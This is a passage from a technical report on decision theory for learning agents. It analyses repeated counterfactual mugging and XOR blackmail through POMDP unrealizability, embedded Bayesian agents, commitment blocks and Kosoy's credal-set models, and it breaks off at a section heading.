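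If the true environment is not on the list, even the predictions may never become accurate. The essay on Bayesianism describes a learner that treats a sequence of coin flips as independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If heads and tails alternate, it settles on a probability of one half, which is wrong but tolerable. If the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, then at the end of each long run the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just come up, right before an even longer run of the other side.

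### Why no POMDP describes either problem

Kosoy claims that repeated counterfactual mugging and repeated XOR blackmail are of this unrealizable kind, because no POMDP matches them. The argument needs only the definition of a POMDP:

1. Take any history h. Its probability, together with a particular sequence of hidden states, is a product of the POMDP's probabilities for states and percepts and the policy's probabilities for actions.
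2. The policy sees only the history, so its factors are the same for every sequence of hidden states. They cancel when the hidden states are conditioned on h, and every policy that could have produced h leads to the same probabilities for the present hidden state.
3. The next percept depends only on the hidden state and the present action. Two agents with the same history and the same present action therefore face the same probabilities for it, whatever they would do later or would have done in another situation.
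4. In the mugging, let two agents have identical histories for ten rounds. In round eleven, one would pay on tails and the other would refuse. The coin lands heads, so their histories still match, yet the first agent receives $10,000 and the second receives nothing. A POMDP has to give the prize a single probability here, which will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two agents.
5. In the blackmail, let the two agents again share ten rounds and differ only in how they would answer a letter in round eleven. The payer gets a letter with probability 0.9 and the refuser with probability 0.1. Any single probability is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

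Kosoy's claim about models is therefore correct, and it holds beyond POMDPs, for every environment of the form ν(e | h, a), however many states it has. Storing Omega's prediction in the hidden state doesn't get around this, because the hidden state can depend on what the agent has done but not on what it would do on tails.

Newcomb's problem with an action predictor passes the same test. The agent sees the contents of box B only after choosing, so the hypothesis "taking only box B fills it" gives the right probabilities for every policy, although it gets the order of events wrong. With a policy predictor, the problem fails the test too. If one agent takes only box B with probability 0.9 and another does so with probability 0.1, and both happen to take only box B, they find it full with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively.

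### How a false model can lead to the right policy

The proof shows that no single POMDP is correct for every policy. But for any given policy, some POMDP matches everything the agent will ever see. An agent that always pays Omega can believe that heads brings $10,000 whatever its policy, and one that always refuses can believe that heads brings nothing. A Bayesian learner may therefore settle on a false model that its experience never contradicts, and that model may even recommend the optimal policy.

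The following example is this report's own reasoning and not a published result. A learner with γ = 0.99 considers three hypotheses about what happens on heads:

- **Linked:** the prize comes if the agent paid on the most recent tails.
- **Free:** the prize always comes.
- **None:** the prize never comes.

Each of these is a simple POMDP, and none describes Omega, who looks at what the agent would do in the current round. A learner that was sure of Linked would pay the $100, because it would then win a prize on every heads until the next tails, and those prizes would be worth about $9,800 on average after discounting.

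A learner that has always paid has received a prize every time the coin landed heads, which rules out None. Linked and Free both predicted every prize, so their relative weights are the same as in the prior. The learner could test Free by refusing to pay until the next heads. If Free were true, the learner would gain $5,050 by never paying again. If Linked were true, the test would cost it about $19,200, mainly in lost prizes. It will therefore keep paying forever if Linked has more than about 21% of the remaining weight, and it will have no regret even though its reason for paying is false.

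A learner that has always refused has received nothing on heads. This rules out Free but leaves the relative weights of Linked and None unchanged. The learner could test Linked by paying until the next heads, which would cost $198 on average if None were true and gain about $490,000 if Linked were true. If Linked has less than about 0.04% of the remaining weight, the test isn't worth it, and the learner refuses forever.

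A learner that does experiment may get a misleading answer, because Omega also responds to the experiment. Suppose the learner normally refuses but pays at random on 1% of tails. It pays once, and the next coin lands heads. In this new round, the learner would almost certainly have refused on tails, so Omega gives no prize. This appears to refute Linked. A learner that plans to pay on every tails until it sees a heads gets the opposite result. When the heads arrives, it would still have paid on tails, so Omega gives the prize.

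| Usual answer on tails | Experiment | Result on the next heads | Hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Pays once at random | Almost never a prize | None |
| Refuses | Plans to pay until the next heads | Prize | Linked |
| Pays | Refuses once at random | Almost always a prize | Free |
| Pays | Plans to refuse until the next heads | No prize | Linked |

Random experiments give the learner evidence against Linked, whether it usually pays or refuses. They can even turn a payer into a refuser, because if it skips one payment and still gets its prize, it has evidence that prizes don't depend on paying. Exploration usually helps a learner correct a false belief, but here the false belief is what keeps the learner paying. Thompson sampling works more like a planned experiment, as long as Omega can see which hypothesis the learner has drawn.

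A learner with so few hypotheses can also end up ruling out all of them. Suppose a payer carries out its planned refusals, gets no prize on the next heads, and decides to resume paying. If another heads comes before the next tails, Omega already gives the prize, because the learner would now pay. This contradicts Linked, since the learner refused on the last tails, and earlier rounds have ruled out Free and None. With no hypotheses left, the learner cannot update by Bayes' rule. A practical learner would need to allow for errors in each hypothesis or consider more hypotheses.

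XOR blackmail has a similar false model, in which the agent's answer to the last letter determines how often letters come. After a payment, 90% of rounds bring a letter, and the other 10% bring termites without one. After a refusal, only 10% of rounds bring a letter. Once a letter has come, there are termites if the agent refuses and none if it pays. The experience of an agent that always refuses fits this model exactly. But in the model, refusing costs $999,000 more than paying and saves only $900 a round afterwards. A learner that believes this model will refuse only if γ is above 0.9991, which corresponds to a horizon of more than a thousand rounds, so it pays when γ = 0.99.

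Kosoy also says that classical agents, such as Bayesian learners with a prior over communicating POMDPs, fail to converge to optimal behaviour in the two problems. In a communicating POMDP the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Linked has this property, and a learner that gives it enough weight does end up paying Omega, so the statement is too strong if it means that every such learner fails. It is right that these learners have no guarantee of success, because success depends on prior weights that a learner's own experience may never correct.

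### Hypotheses about the policy

One response is to widen the list of hypotheses so that an environment can depend on the agent's whole policy π as well as on its history and action, as in the decision processes that Bell and colleagues studied. The list can then include the true rule, that the agent gets the prize on heads if π pays on tails, so the learner can satisfy realizability.

A learner that always refuses sees the same thing whether Omega rewards payers or rewards nobody, so it still has to change its policy to find out. Even a learner that knows the true rule can fail to pay because of how it plans. After tails, refusing now and paying from the next round on is worth $100 more than paying now and in every later round. The same is true after every later tails, so a planner that reconsiders after each observation never pays unless it can commit to a policy before the coin lands.

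Another way to widen the list is to include environments that contain a copy of the learner. Once the learner's program is fixed, Omega's rule becomes an ordinary function of the history. Omega runs the program on the history followed by tails, and gives the prize if the program pays. This doesn't conflict with the proof, because a different learner would face a different function.

The learner's list must then include an environment that computes what the learner does. The essay on Bayesianism argues that no agent can include one, because a hypothesis can't be more computationally complex than the agent holding it. An agent can't have a perfect model of Omega if Omega has a perfect model of the agent.

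*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* shows how idealised agents can avoid this problem. It gives programs access to a "reflective oracle", which answers whether a program's probability of producing a certain output exceeds a given number, even if that program also consults the oracle. When the probability exactly equals the number, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents a program from creating a contradiction by doing the opposite of whatever the oracle says. The resulting class of environments includes environments that contain Bayesian agents as powerful as the learner. No computer can run the oracle exactly, but a program can approximate it ever more closely.

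Suppose, then, that a learner in the mugging has a correct model of Omega and of itself. This still doesn't settle whether it pays. A learner that refuses after every history correctly expects no prizes, and given that expectation refusing is its best choice. Now take a learner that pays as long as it has never refused, but would refuse for ever after a single refusal. It correctly expects that one refusal would end its own payments and so its prizes, which makes paying its best choice. Both learners are right about what they will see and about what would follow if they deviated. One averages $0 a round and the other $4,950. (This comparison, too, is the report's own.)

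### Embedded Bayesian agents

Meulemans and colleagues developed a full theory from the idea of a learner that models itself. Each hypothesis of their "embedded Bayesian agents" describes a universe and assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates on its action before predicting what will happen. Taking an action raises the weight of the universes in which the agent was likely to take it, which can change what the agent expects from everything else, including copies of itself.

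The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the present round. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being its copy, and m is the prior probability that a policy drawn at random would always defect against a defector. If α exceeds m/(1 + m), the agents may defect for a while, but eventually their record of identical moves makes cooperating strong enough evidence that the other will cooperate, and they cooperate from then on. If α is lower, they defect forever. With m = 0.1, the threshold is about 9%.

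Meulemans and colleagues assume that the true universe, including the agent, has a positive prior weight, and that the agent considers every history possible. They prove that the agent's predictions of its percepts and its own actions then converge to the truth. They also prove that in repeated games where the players know their payoffs and see each other's moves, the agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs and those beliefs nearly match what actually happens.

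A weaker version of this result holds when agents have private information and must learn their rewards, as in the mugging and the blackmail. In this setting, Meulemans and colleagues also prove that any deterministic policies can form a subjective equilibrium if the agents hold suitable beliefs about the actions they never take. Always refusing Omega and always paying can each be such an equilibrium. They conclude that Bayesian learning must be combined with robust exploration, which they leave to future work.

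Their theorems therefore don't show that an embedded agent reaches the optimal policy in either problem. Their worked examples are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. They use evidential decision theory to evaluate single actions. They set aside functional decision theory and a version of evidential decision theory that evaluates whole policies, partly because both are hard to formalise in their setting.

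Their rule gives an uncertain answer in the mugging. An agent that is unsure whether it is a payer can treat paying on tails as evidence that it is one, and therefore that later heads will bring prizes. With γ = 0.99, prizes on all later heads are worth $495,000 after discounting, so a $100 payment is worth making if it raises the expected chance of those prizes by more than about 0.02 percentage points. But once the agent has learned that it refuses, it considers paying almost impossible. What it expects to follow a payment then depends on whether its prior treats the payment as evidence that it is a different kind of agent or as a slip.

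In XOR blackmail, the rule wrongly favours paying, as evidential decision theory does. Even if paying shows that the agent will pay after every later letter, the extra cost of $900 a round comes to $89,100 at γ = 0.99, far less than the $999,000 that paying seems to save.

The fully general version of these agents is incomputable, and Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation will probably omit the true universe from its list of hypotheses. Kosoy's alternative uses hypotheses that leave part of the environment unspecified, instead of seeking a complete list.

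## Is it fair to expect a learner to pay the mugger, and would commitment help?

A learner that refuses to pay Omega has failed only by the standard that it should act after tails as it would have chosen to act before the coin fell. Many philosophers reject that standard. If they are right, the value learner's refusal is not a mistake.

### Judging the policy or judging the act

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) judge a decision theory by "whether you win", by which they mean getting the most utility. If we count all the rounds, a payer wins in the repeated mugging by $4,950 a round.

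The one-shot version was meant to make this answer uncomfortable. *Counterfactual Mugging* tells the reader not to care about any part of reality where the coin landed differently.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay and seldom threatens people who would refuse, so functional decision theory recommends refusing. Schwarz calls this advice insane because the threat has already arrived, and he thinks how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to the right choice in it. He doesn't discuss the mugging, but the same reasoning applies, since an agent asked to pay after the coin lands tails can't change the result.

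Schwarz grants that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population. In a January 2019 comment, he prefers a test that compares results across many decision problems "no matter how these problems came about". Among agents that have just seen tails, refusers are always $100 ahead. In XOR blackmail, the result depends on which agents are compared. Payers holding a letter are $999,000 better off than refusers holding one, and refusers come out ahead, by $1,000, only if one compares agents whose houses are in the same condition. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is better.

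Yudkowsky and Soares tried to settle the matter by comparing theories only on "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the dilemma. The mugging is fair by this definition. Schwarz answers that the disagreement is about what "depends" means. Evidential decision theorists can read it as evidential dependence, and on that reading their own theory often does best. Causal decision theorists can say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in box B. Schwarz knows of no neutral definition under which functional decision theory always wins.

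Some writers separate choosing a policy from choosing an act. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, presents paying as a way to cooperate with one's past self, and leaves open whether the act is rational. A reader suggested to Schmied that the rational algorithm to adopt needn't output the rational act, much as the best moral rule can require an act that isn't the best available. Schmied disagrees and thinks the act is correct too. Philosophers have an older debate about "resoluteness", or sticking to a plan against one's present preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, some of which start from the value of not reconsidering a plan.

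This dispute matters much less when the mugging is repeated. In the single case, the $4,950 is an average over one outcome that happened and one that didn't. In a hundred rounds, about fifty tosses land heads, so an agent that pays collects about $500,000 and hands over about $5,000. Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to count such effects when they follow from the agent's own dispositions, as an engineer would when trying to build an agent with the highest lifetime score. One can still say that an agent that refuses chose well on every tails and only got worse outcomes on heads, but that doesn't help the engineer.

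### Can a learner face a single case?

Abram Demski, who helped develop the theory of bounded inductive agents, doubts that there is a right answer when the mugging happens only once. An agent can be confident that it is dealing with Omega only if it has somehow learned this, and an agent that has had no chance to learn might reasonably do anything. An agent that hasn't met Omega before could still generalise from similar situations, but Demski expects this to work much like repetition, so the repeated problem is the natural place to start.

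Chris Leong replied on LessWrong that an agent can learn the rules by watching others or from a trustworthy witness, and then face the mugging once, unprepared. He said that studying some repeated problems may help us understand learning, but doesn't turn this problem into a repeated one. He also called the appeal to averages circular, because the average includes the heads case, and the dispute is about whether heads should matter after the coin lands tails. Demski answered that decision theory is thinking done ahead of time to guide later choices, and that both sides of the coin are still possible at that stage. Leong thought this came close to proving the conclusion by definition.

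Demski is surely right that a learner's confidence must come from somewhere, but this alone doesn't favour paying. A value learner in the repeated mugging has as much experience as it could need, and it still refuses to pay. Experience can settle whether the learner should pay only once someone has decided whether it should do well after each observation or over whole rounds.

Leong prefers a variant called the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, which he and another forum writer proposed independently. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays gets $9,900 either way, while one that always refuses gets nothing. The refuser is poorer in the actual world, so the charge of circularity doesn't apply here. The result doesn't directly apply to the mugging, where a refuser that sees tails is $100 richer.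 Value learners also fail in the variant. On each side, paying costs $100 and the prize depends on the agent's answer on the other side, so they learn to refuse on both and give up $9,900 every round.

In 2019, Vanessa Kosoy was not convinced that counterfactual mugging is a fair problem, meaning one that any sophisticated agent should be able to solve. She couldn't see how an agent would learn from observation that Omega responds to what the agent would have done. An agent that always refuses gets no evidence of this, but it could find out by changing its policy for a while, if Omega could see that the change was genuine.

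### Binding the agent for a stretch of rounds

Kosoy suggested letting the agent commit in advance, which makes the claim about Omega testable. Everitt and colleagues describe such a commitment device for Newcomb's problem. The agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that charges it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, because the contract makes taking only box B the better option, so the predictor fills the box. In the mugging, a contract with a $101 fine for refusing would work the same way. A causal agent that knew the rules would pay up to $4,950 for that contract before the coin was tossed, and nothing once it had landed tails.

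A learner that doesn't know the rules can't calculate the value of a contract, but it can estimate it by trying. Suppose the learner binds itself for ten rounds at a time, alternating between a block where it pays on every tails and a block where it refuses on every tails. At the end of each block, it records its average reward over all ten rounds, including those that landed heads.

Paying blocks average $4,950 a round and refusing blocks $0. A paying block earns less than a refusing one only if all ten tosses land tails, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The learner now faces a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Standard methods choose the worse-looking option less and less often. One of them adds a bonus to each option's average reward so far and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the option is tried more. With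 such a method, the share of refusing blocks goes to zero, and so does the regret per round.

The block learner receives the same rewards as a value learner, but it credits a policy with all the rewards it receives while following that policy, including the prizes on heads.

In XOR blackmail, the learner loses an average of $100,900 a round in blocks of paying and $100,000 in blocks of refusing. Refusing is better, but the $900 difference is hard to detect because termites strike at random and cost $1,000,000, which gives the result of a single round a standard deviation of about $300,000. The learner needs nearly 900,000 rounds of each policy before the difference is twice its standard error. In the mugging, about four rounds of paying are enough by the same measure. An agent with γ = 0.99 discounts future rounds too heavily to have any reason to run the blackmail test, so the guarantee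 for the blackmail is meaningful only when γ is very close to 1.

Commitment also removes most of the difference between action predictors and policy predictors, because the agent never randomises within a block. This helps in Newcomb's problem, where value learners can't settle on one-boxing against a policy predictor. With either predictor, blocks of one-boxing average $1,000,000 a round and blocks of two-boxing average $1,000.

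All of this requires the predictor to know which commitment the agent has made. Suppose Omega knows only that the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pay or refuse in each block, and not how that toss came out. Omega then gives the prize on half of the rounds in which its own coin lands heads, in both kinds of block. Paying blocks average $2,450 a round and refusing blocks $2,500, so the learner concludes that it should refuse.

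Testing policies also takes much longer as the number of situations grows. With ten observations and two possible actions after each, a value learner keeps twenty estimates, but there are 1,024 deterministic policies to test. If the action may depend on the whole history, there are infinitely many.

### How long should a commitment last?

Demski worried that, under Kosoy's proposal, a learner might make a foolish commitment before it knew enough about the world, and then suffer for it forever. Kosoy replied that commitments must expire after a finite time. In the mugging, a ten-round commitment to refuse costs $49,500 compared with paying, and the learner can then choose again. Expiry doesn't protect an agent in an environment where one mistake does permanent harm, but Kosoy regards that as a separate problem, since such an environment can ruin a learner even without commitments.

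Neither Demski nor Kosoy thought the matter was settled. Demski disliked having to pick an arbitrary cutoff, and Kosoy thought the agent might be able to choose any finite cutoff as it went along. Demski also saw a problem when agents deal with each other, since each may gain by committing before the others and so commit when it knows least. He had seen a similar trade-off in work on agents that fix a policy after a limited amount of thought. The earlier such an agent fixes its policy, the more it gains from having chosen in advance, but the longer it takes to make good choices. He wanted to judge a commitment scheme by whether it leads to a good bound on regret.

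Under the rules of the repeated mugging, a commitment needs to last only one round, provided it begins before the toss. But a learner that doesn't know the rules doesn't know that one round is enough. Suppose Omega awarded this week's prizes according to last week's commitment, and the learner picked a new commitment at random every day. The prizes would then be unrelated to the commitment in force, and refusing would look $50 a round better than paying. If each commitment lasted a year, paying would look far better.

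One schedule avoids a fixed cutoff by letting the blocks grow slowly, with the kth block lasting k rounds. The blocks eventually outlast any fixed delay in the predictor's response. After K blocks the agent has played about K²/2 rounds, so a foolish commitment in the latest block affects only about 2/K of them. This is enough for an agent whose horizon grows without limit. But if an agent cares only about the next hundred rounds, a block of two hundred is effectively permanent, and the agent has to guess the right block length from the start.

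### Treating the policy as evidence

An agent with a probability model of its environment might not need to try out policies. It could calculate its expected reward given that it follows each policy, and choose the policy with the highest expected reward. Everitt and colleagues worked out a version of this for agents that act many times. Their agent has a model μ that assigns probabilities to hidden facts, the agent's observations, and its own actions.

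The two evidential theories differ in how the agent predicts its next percept e. An action-evidential agent uses μ(e | h, a), where h is the history and a is its next action. A policy-evidential agent uses μ(e | h, a, π), where π is everything it plans to do until the end of a finite lifetime. Both theories require a policy that chooses the action with the highest value after every history.

That last requirement is enough to stop the agent from paying in a single mugging, since refusing is better after tails and no later percept can change that. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Both kinds of evidential agent decline to look, because they would take both boxes after seeing the contents. An agent in the mugging can't protect itself this way, since Omega's demand reveals how the coin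 landed.

Choosing a policy before the toss wouldn't help either if following a policy still meant only that the agent's actual actions agree with it. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be a payer or a refuser, which with the coin gives four equally likely cases. A payer gets $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, and a refuser gets nothing on either. After heads the agent has nothing to decide, so its actions agree with both policies whether it is a payer or a refuser. "I follow the policy of paying" therefore excludes only the refuser who sees tails, and the other three cases average $3,300. "I follow the policy of refusing" excludes only the payer who sees tails, and the remaining cases average $3,333, so refusing looks about $33 better even before the toss.

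The same calculation for XOR blackmail gives an expected loss of about $53,100 for a policy of paying and about $181,800 for one of refusing, so the agent favours paying both before and after a letter comes. Neither calculation is in the paper, but an agent in one of its examples makes a similar mistake. In that example, a parasite makes people fond of cats. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten it meets, takes this plan as evidence that it doesn't have the parasite, and skips a medical test that the action-evidential agent would pay for.

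The calculation is correct if the agent conditions on what it would do on tails, whichever way the coin lands. The expected values are then the averages per round, which favour paying in the mugging. The same method favours refusing in the blackmail. It requires a model in which the agent's disposition is a separate variable that the predictor responds to. The agent must also choose before it observes anything and keep to its choice afterwards.

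The block learner estimates these same averages from experience. It chooses which policy to try next by its own schedule or a random draw, so a hidden factor such as the parasite can't make one policy look healthier than the other.

These methods differ considerably in what an agent must be given before it starts. Everitt and colleagues assume an accurate model because they are interested in planning problems, not poor modelling. The entries for their theories below are for a single round.

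| Method | What the agent needs at the outset | Mugging | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning over blocks | A list of policies, and a way to bind itself that the predictor can see in time | Pays | Refuses, after a very long time |
| Action- or policy-evidential theory of Everitt and colleagues | An accurate model of the environment and of its own likely actions | Refuses | Pays |
| Expected value given its disposition, with a binding choice in advance | An accurate model of how the predictor responds to its disposition, and a way to bind itself | Pays | Refuses |

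## How do sets of probabilities deal with XOR blackmail?

A hypothesis can cover only part of what might happen. For example, an agent could be confident that termites appear in one round in ten but have no view about when letters arrive. Kosoy calls such a hypothesis an incomplete model, and in 2019 she argued that a learner with incomplete models would learn to refuse the blackmailer.

Her earlier essay *Attacking the Grain of Truth Problem Using Bayes-Savage Agents* gives a small example. A model of two bits might require them to differ without specifying the probability that the first bit is 0. The essay is motivated by the idea that an agent may notice some regularities in what a predictor does even when it can't simulate the predictor.

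### Credal sets and the worst case

The mathematics comes from an older theory of imprecise probability, which Isaac Levi and Peter Walley championed. Levi's term "credal set" here means a closed convex set of probability distributions. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set includes its boundary. Levi thought that an agent who saw the evidence perfectly clearly could still decline to choose one distribution. He wrote that a precise judgement may be "unwarranted and arbitrary", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* uses lower expectations, which carry the same information as closed convex sets.

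The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the idea with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A bet that pays $90 on red has an expected value of $30 under every distribution in the set, while the same bet on blue has an expected value between $0 and $60. The lower expectation of a bet is its lowest expected value across the set, so it is $30 for red and $0 for blue.

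The worst-case rule, which philosophers call Γ-maximin, is to choose the option with the highest lower expectation, in this case the bet on red. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* describes several rival rules. One, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best according to at least one distribution in the set, so it would allow either bet. The worst-case rule is attractive for a theory of learning because it guarantees that the agent will get at least the lower expectation on average if the true distribution is in the set.

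An agent that follows the rule can choose badly if it considers one choice at a time. In an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, someone offers an agent two bets in a row on one toss of a coin with unknown bias. One bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each bet alone could have an expected value as low as −$10, so an agent that judges them separately declines both, even though taking both guarantees $5. Chandler replies that the agent should consider its other choice when valuing each bet. Kosoy's essay goes further by applying the decision rule to whole policies.

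One large credal set covering every possibility would be useless for learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem called belief inertia: if an agent's probability for a hypothesis ranges from 0 to 1 before it sees some evidence, it will usually still range from 0 to 1 afterwards. Kosoy's agents therefore have a list of hypotheses with ordinary prior weights, and each hypothesis is a credal set. If hypothesis Φᵢ has weight wᵢ, the value of a policy π under the worst-case rule is

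V(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ × min E(reward | μ, π),

where the minimum runs over all the environments μ in Φᵢ.

Kosoy originally used minimax regret in her essay instead of this rule. Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one for the given environment. She objected that the plain worst-case rule gives no guidance to an agent choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts, because no policy can guarantee more than the minimum payout. Splitting the possibilities into many hypotheses removes much of this difficulty, because "the third machine pays at least $5 on average" can then be a hypothesis with its own guarantee.

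### Two rival models of the blackmail

Kosoy made her argument about XOR blackmail in a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). She compares two incomplete models, Φ₁ and Φ₂.

In the **termite-rate model (Φ₁)**, termites come with probability p and cost c, whatever the agent does. The model doesn't constrain when letters arrive. An agent that always refuses is certain to average −pc, which is −$100,000 in the running example. An agent that always pays could average as low as −$101,000, because a letter might come in every round.

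In the **prevention model (Φ₂)**, paying prevents termites. This is causally wrong, but against an action predictor no observation contradicts it, because an agent that would pay never gets a letter when it has termites. However, the model also doesn't specify when letters come. In the worst case, no letter ever comes and every house has termites, so the model guarantees only −c, or −$1,000,000.

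An agent drawn to the better guarantee therefore follows the termite-rate model and refuses. The formula for V(π) makes the reason more precise. If the two models have weights w₁ and w₂, the values are:

- always refuse: −100,000w₁ − 1,000,000w₂
- always pay: −101,000w₁ − 1,000,000w₂

The prevention model contributes the same amount to both lines, because in its worst case the agent never gets a chance to pay. So refusing is better by 1,000w₁, even if the agent considers the prevention model far more likely. Kosoy says that the prevention model will have no effect on the agent's eventual behaviour.

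She also claims that an agent whose prior contains the termite-rate model will converge to an average payoff of at least −pc, as long as the prior is learnable, which needs its own proof. Termites alone already cost the agent an average of pc, or $100,000, a round, so if she is right, the share of rounds in which it pays must shrink to zero.

The prevention model is a rather weak alternative, though, and Kosoy's comment doesn't consider stronger ones. Suppose the agent has been refusing to pay. It has seen letters in one round out of ten, always followed by termites, and no termites in the other rounds. This record also fits a model in which letters come in 10% of rounds whatever the agent does, termites come only after letters, and paying prevents the termites. Under this model, paying on every letter loses an average of $100 per round, while refusing loses $100,000. An agent that gives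 this model even 1.1% as much weight as the termite-rate model will want to try paying.

The trial exposes the error because letters arrive in about nine rounds out of ten once the agent adopts a policy of paying. If the model were true, the chance of nine or more letters in ten rounds would be less than one in a hundred million. This works only if the agent pays consistently. If it pays only on a random 1% of letters, an action predictor sends letters in 10.8% of rounds, and every payment appears to have prevented termites.

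A rival hypothesis in which paying reduces termites only slightly takes much longer to reject. If paying reduced the termite rate from 10% to 9.8%, a policy of paying would lose only about $98,900 a round. The agent would need about 90,000 rounds of paying to rule out a reduction that small at two standard errors. With the termite-rate model, the agent can avoid directly measuring the $900 advantage of refusing, but only if its list doesn't include many close rivals like this one.

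### What the termite-rate model contains

Kosoy loosely describes the model as one in which the probability of termites is p whether or not a letter arrived and whether or not the agent paid. This is false as a claim about conditional probabilities, because when the agent refuses, termites occur in every round with a letter and in no other round. A model in which termites were independent of letters would conflict with the data almost immediately.

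The argument works if the model fixes only the overall probability of termites. Let x be the probability of a letter when the house has termites, and y the probability of a letter when it doesn't. The termite-rate model then contains every pair of values of x and y between 0 and 1:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.1x | 0.9y |
| No letter | 0.1(1 − x) | 0.9(1 − y) |

The column totals are always 0.1 and 0.9. Independence is the special case x = y. An agent that refuses faces x = 1 and y = 0, while one that pays faces x = 0 and y = 1. An agent that pays with probability q against a policy predictor faces x = 1 − q and y = q. The set contains all of these distributions, as well as those produced by inaccurate predictors and by blackmailers who send letters at random.

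The termite-rate model contains a suitable environment for each deterministic policy, so it avoids the earlier problem that no single POMDP is right for every policy. For this to hold over many rounds, x and y must be able to vary with the history, since the agent's answer may change too.

(An agent that randomises against an action predictor needs a slightly larger set, because its payments are then correlated with the absence of termites. The overall probability of termites is still 0.1, so refusing has the same guarantee.)

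### What happens when the letter arrives?

So far the agent has chosen its policy before seeing whether a letter comes. The standard way to update a credal set is to condition every distribution in it on the new observation, dropping any that gave the observation probability zero. After a letter, the probability of termites under the termite-rate model becomes

P(termites | letter) = 0.1x / (0.1x + 0.9y).

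Depending on x and y, this can be anything from 0 to 1. The agent started with a precise probability of 0.1 and now has no idea whether its house has termites. If no letter had come, it would have been just as ignorant. Writers on imprecise probability call this widening "dilation", and the philosopher Roger White considers it a sign that something is wrong with the theory. If the agent knows that it will soon be completely unsure whatever it observes, he asks, why isn't it completely unsure now? Defenders reply that the same observation can support very different conclusions under different members of the set, and that the update has to reflect this.

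The table gives the guarantees for each policy before a letter, and for each action once the letter is in the agent's hand.

| | Before any letter | After conditioning on a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Termite-rate model, refuse | −$100,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Termite-rate model, pay | −$101,000 | −$1,001,000 |
| Prevention model, refuse | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Prevention model, pay | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 |

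If the agent has only the termite-rate model, it still refuses to pay, because in the worst case termites are certain whether or not it pays, and paying adds $1,000 to the loss.

An agent that considers both models and plans afresh after the letter arrives will pay if the prevention model has more than one thousandth of the combined weight. The prevention model's guarantee was poor only because the letter might not come. Now that it has come, paying guarantees a loss of no more than $1,000 under that model, while the best guarantee under the termite-rate model has fallen to −$1,000,000. Experience won't correct the agent, because it finds no termites every time it pays. Kosoy's argument therefore depends on the agent choosing its policy before the letter arrives and keeping to it.

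Even an agent that knew the blackmailer's exact rule would pay if it conditioned on the letter, for the same reason an evidential decision theorist would.

Conflicts between plans made before and after an observation are well known in the study of credal sets. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) describes an agent that has to guess a bit Y, which is 1 with probability 2/3, after seeing another bit X whose relation to Y is unknown. Before seeing X, the best worst-case plan is to guess 1 whatever X turns out to be, which is wrong a third of the time. After seeing X and conditioning every distribution on it, the agent prefers to guess by tossing a fair coin, which is wrong half the time. It prefers the coin whether X is 0 or 1, and could have predicted this before seeing X.

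The termite-rate model has the same structure as this example, with termites as Y and the letter as X. An agent using only this model still refuses to pay, but only because paying does nothing useful. If someone offered a $200,000 treatment that was sure to prevent the damage, the agent would plan to decline it, since termites cost only $100,000 a round on average. But whether or not a letter arrived, once the agent conditioned its set of probabilities on that observation, it would compare the price with a possible loss of $1,000,000, so it would buy the treatment in every round.

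Grünwald and Halpern explain the change of mind by imagining a bookie who picks the distribution that is worst for the agent. The advance plan is right if the bookie must pick before the observation, and conditioning is right if the bookie can pick afterwards. In the blackmail, a bookie who picks afterwards can make termites certain if a letter arrives and also if none does. Together, these choices would put termites in every house, which the termite-rate model rules out.

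Conditioning is provably safe when the set is "rectangular", meaning that combining any member's probabilities for the observation with any members' conditional probabilities afterwards always gives a distribution in the set. The termite-rate model isn't rectangular. Adding distributions until it is rectangular would make the agent consistent, but would discard what the agent knew about the termite rate. The larger set would include the distribution in which termites always come, so the guarantee for refusing would drop to −$1,000,000.

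In the essay, Kosoy accepts that conditioning conflicts with the advance plan and requires the agent to fix its entire policy at the start. Infra-Bayesianism later replaced this requirement with a different update rule, which tracks what the agent stood to gain or lose in situations that did not occur.

### Why the same method seemed to fail in the mugging

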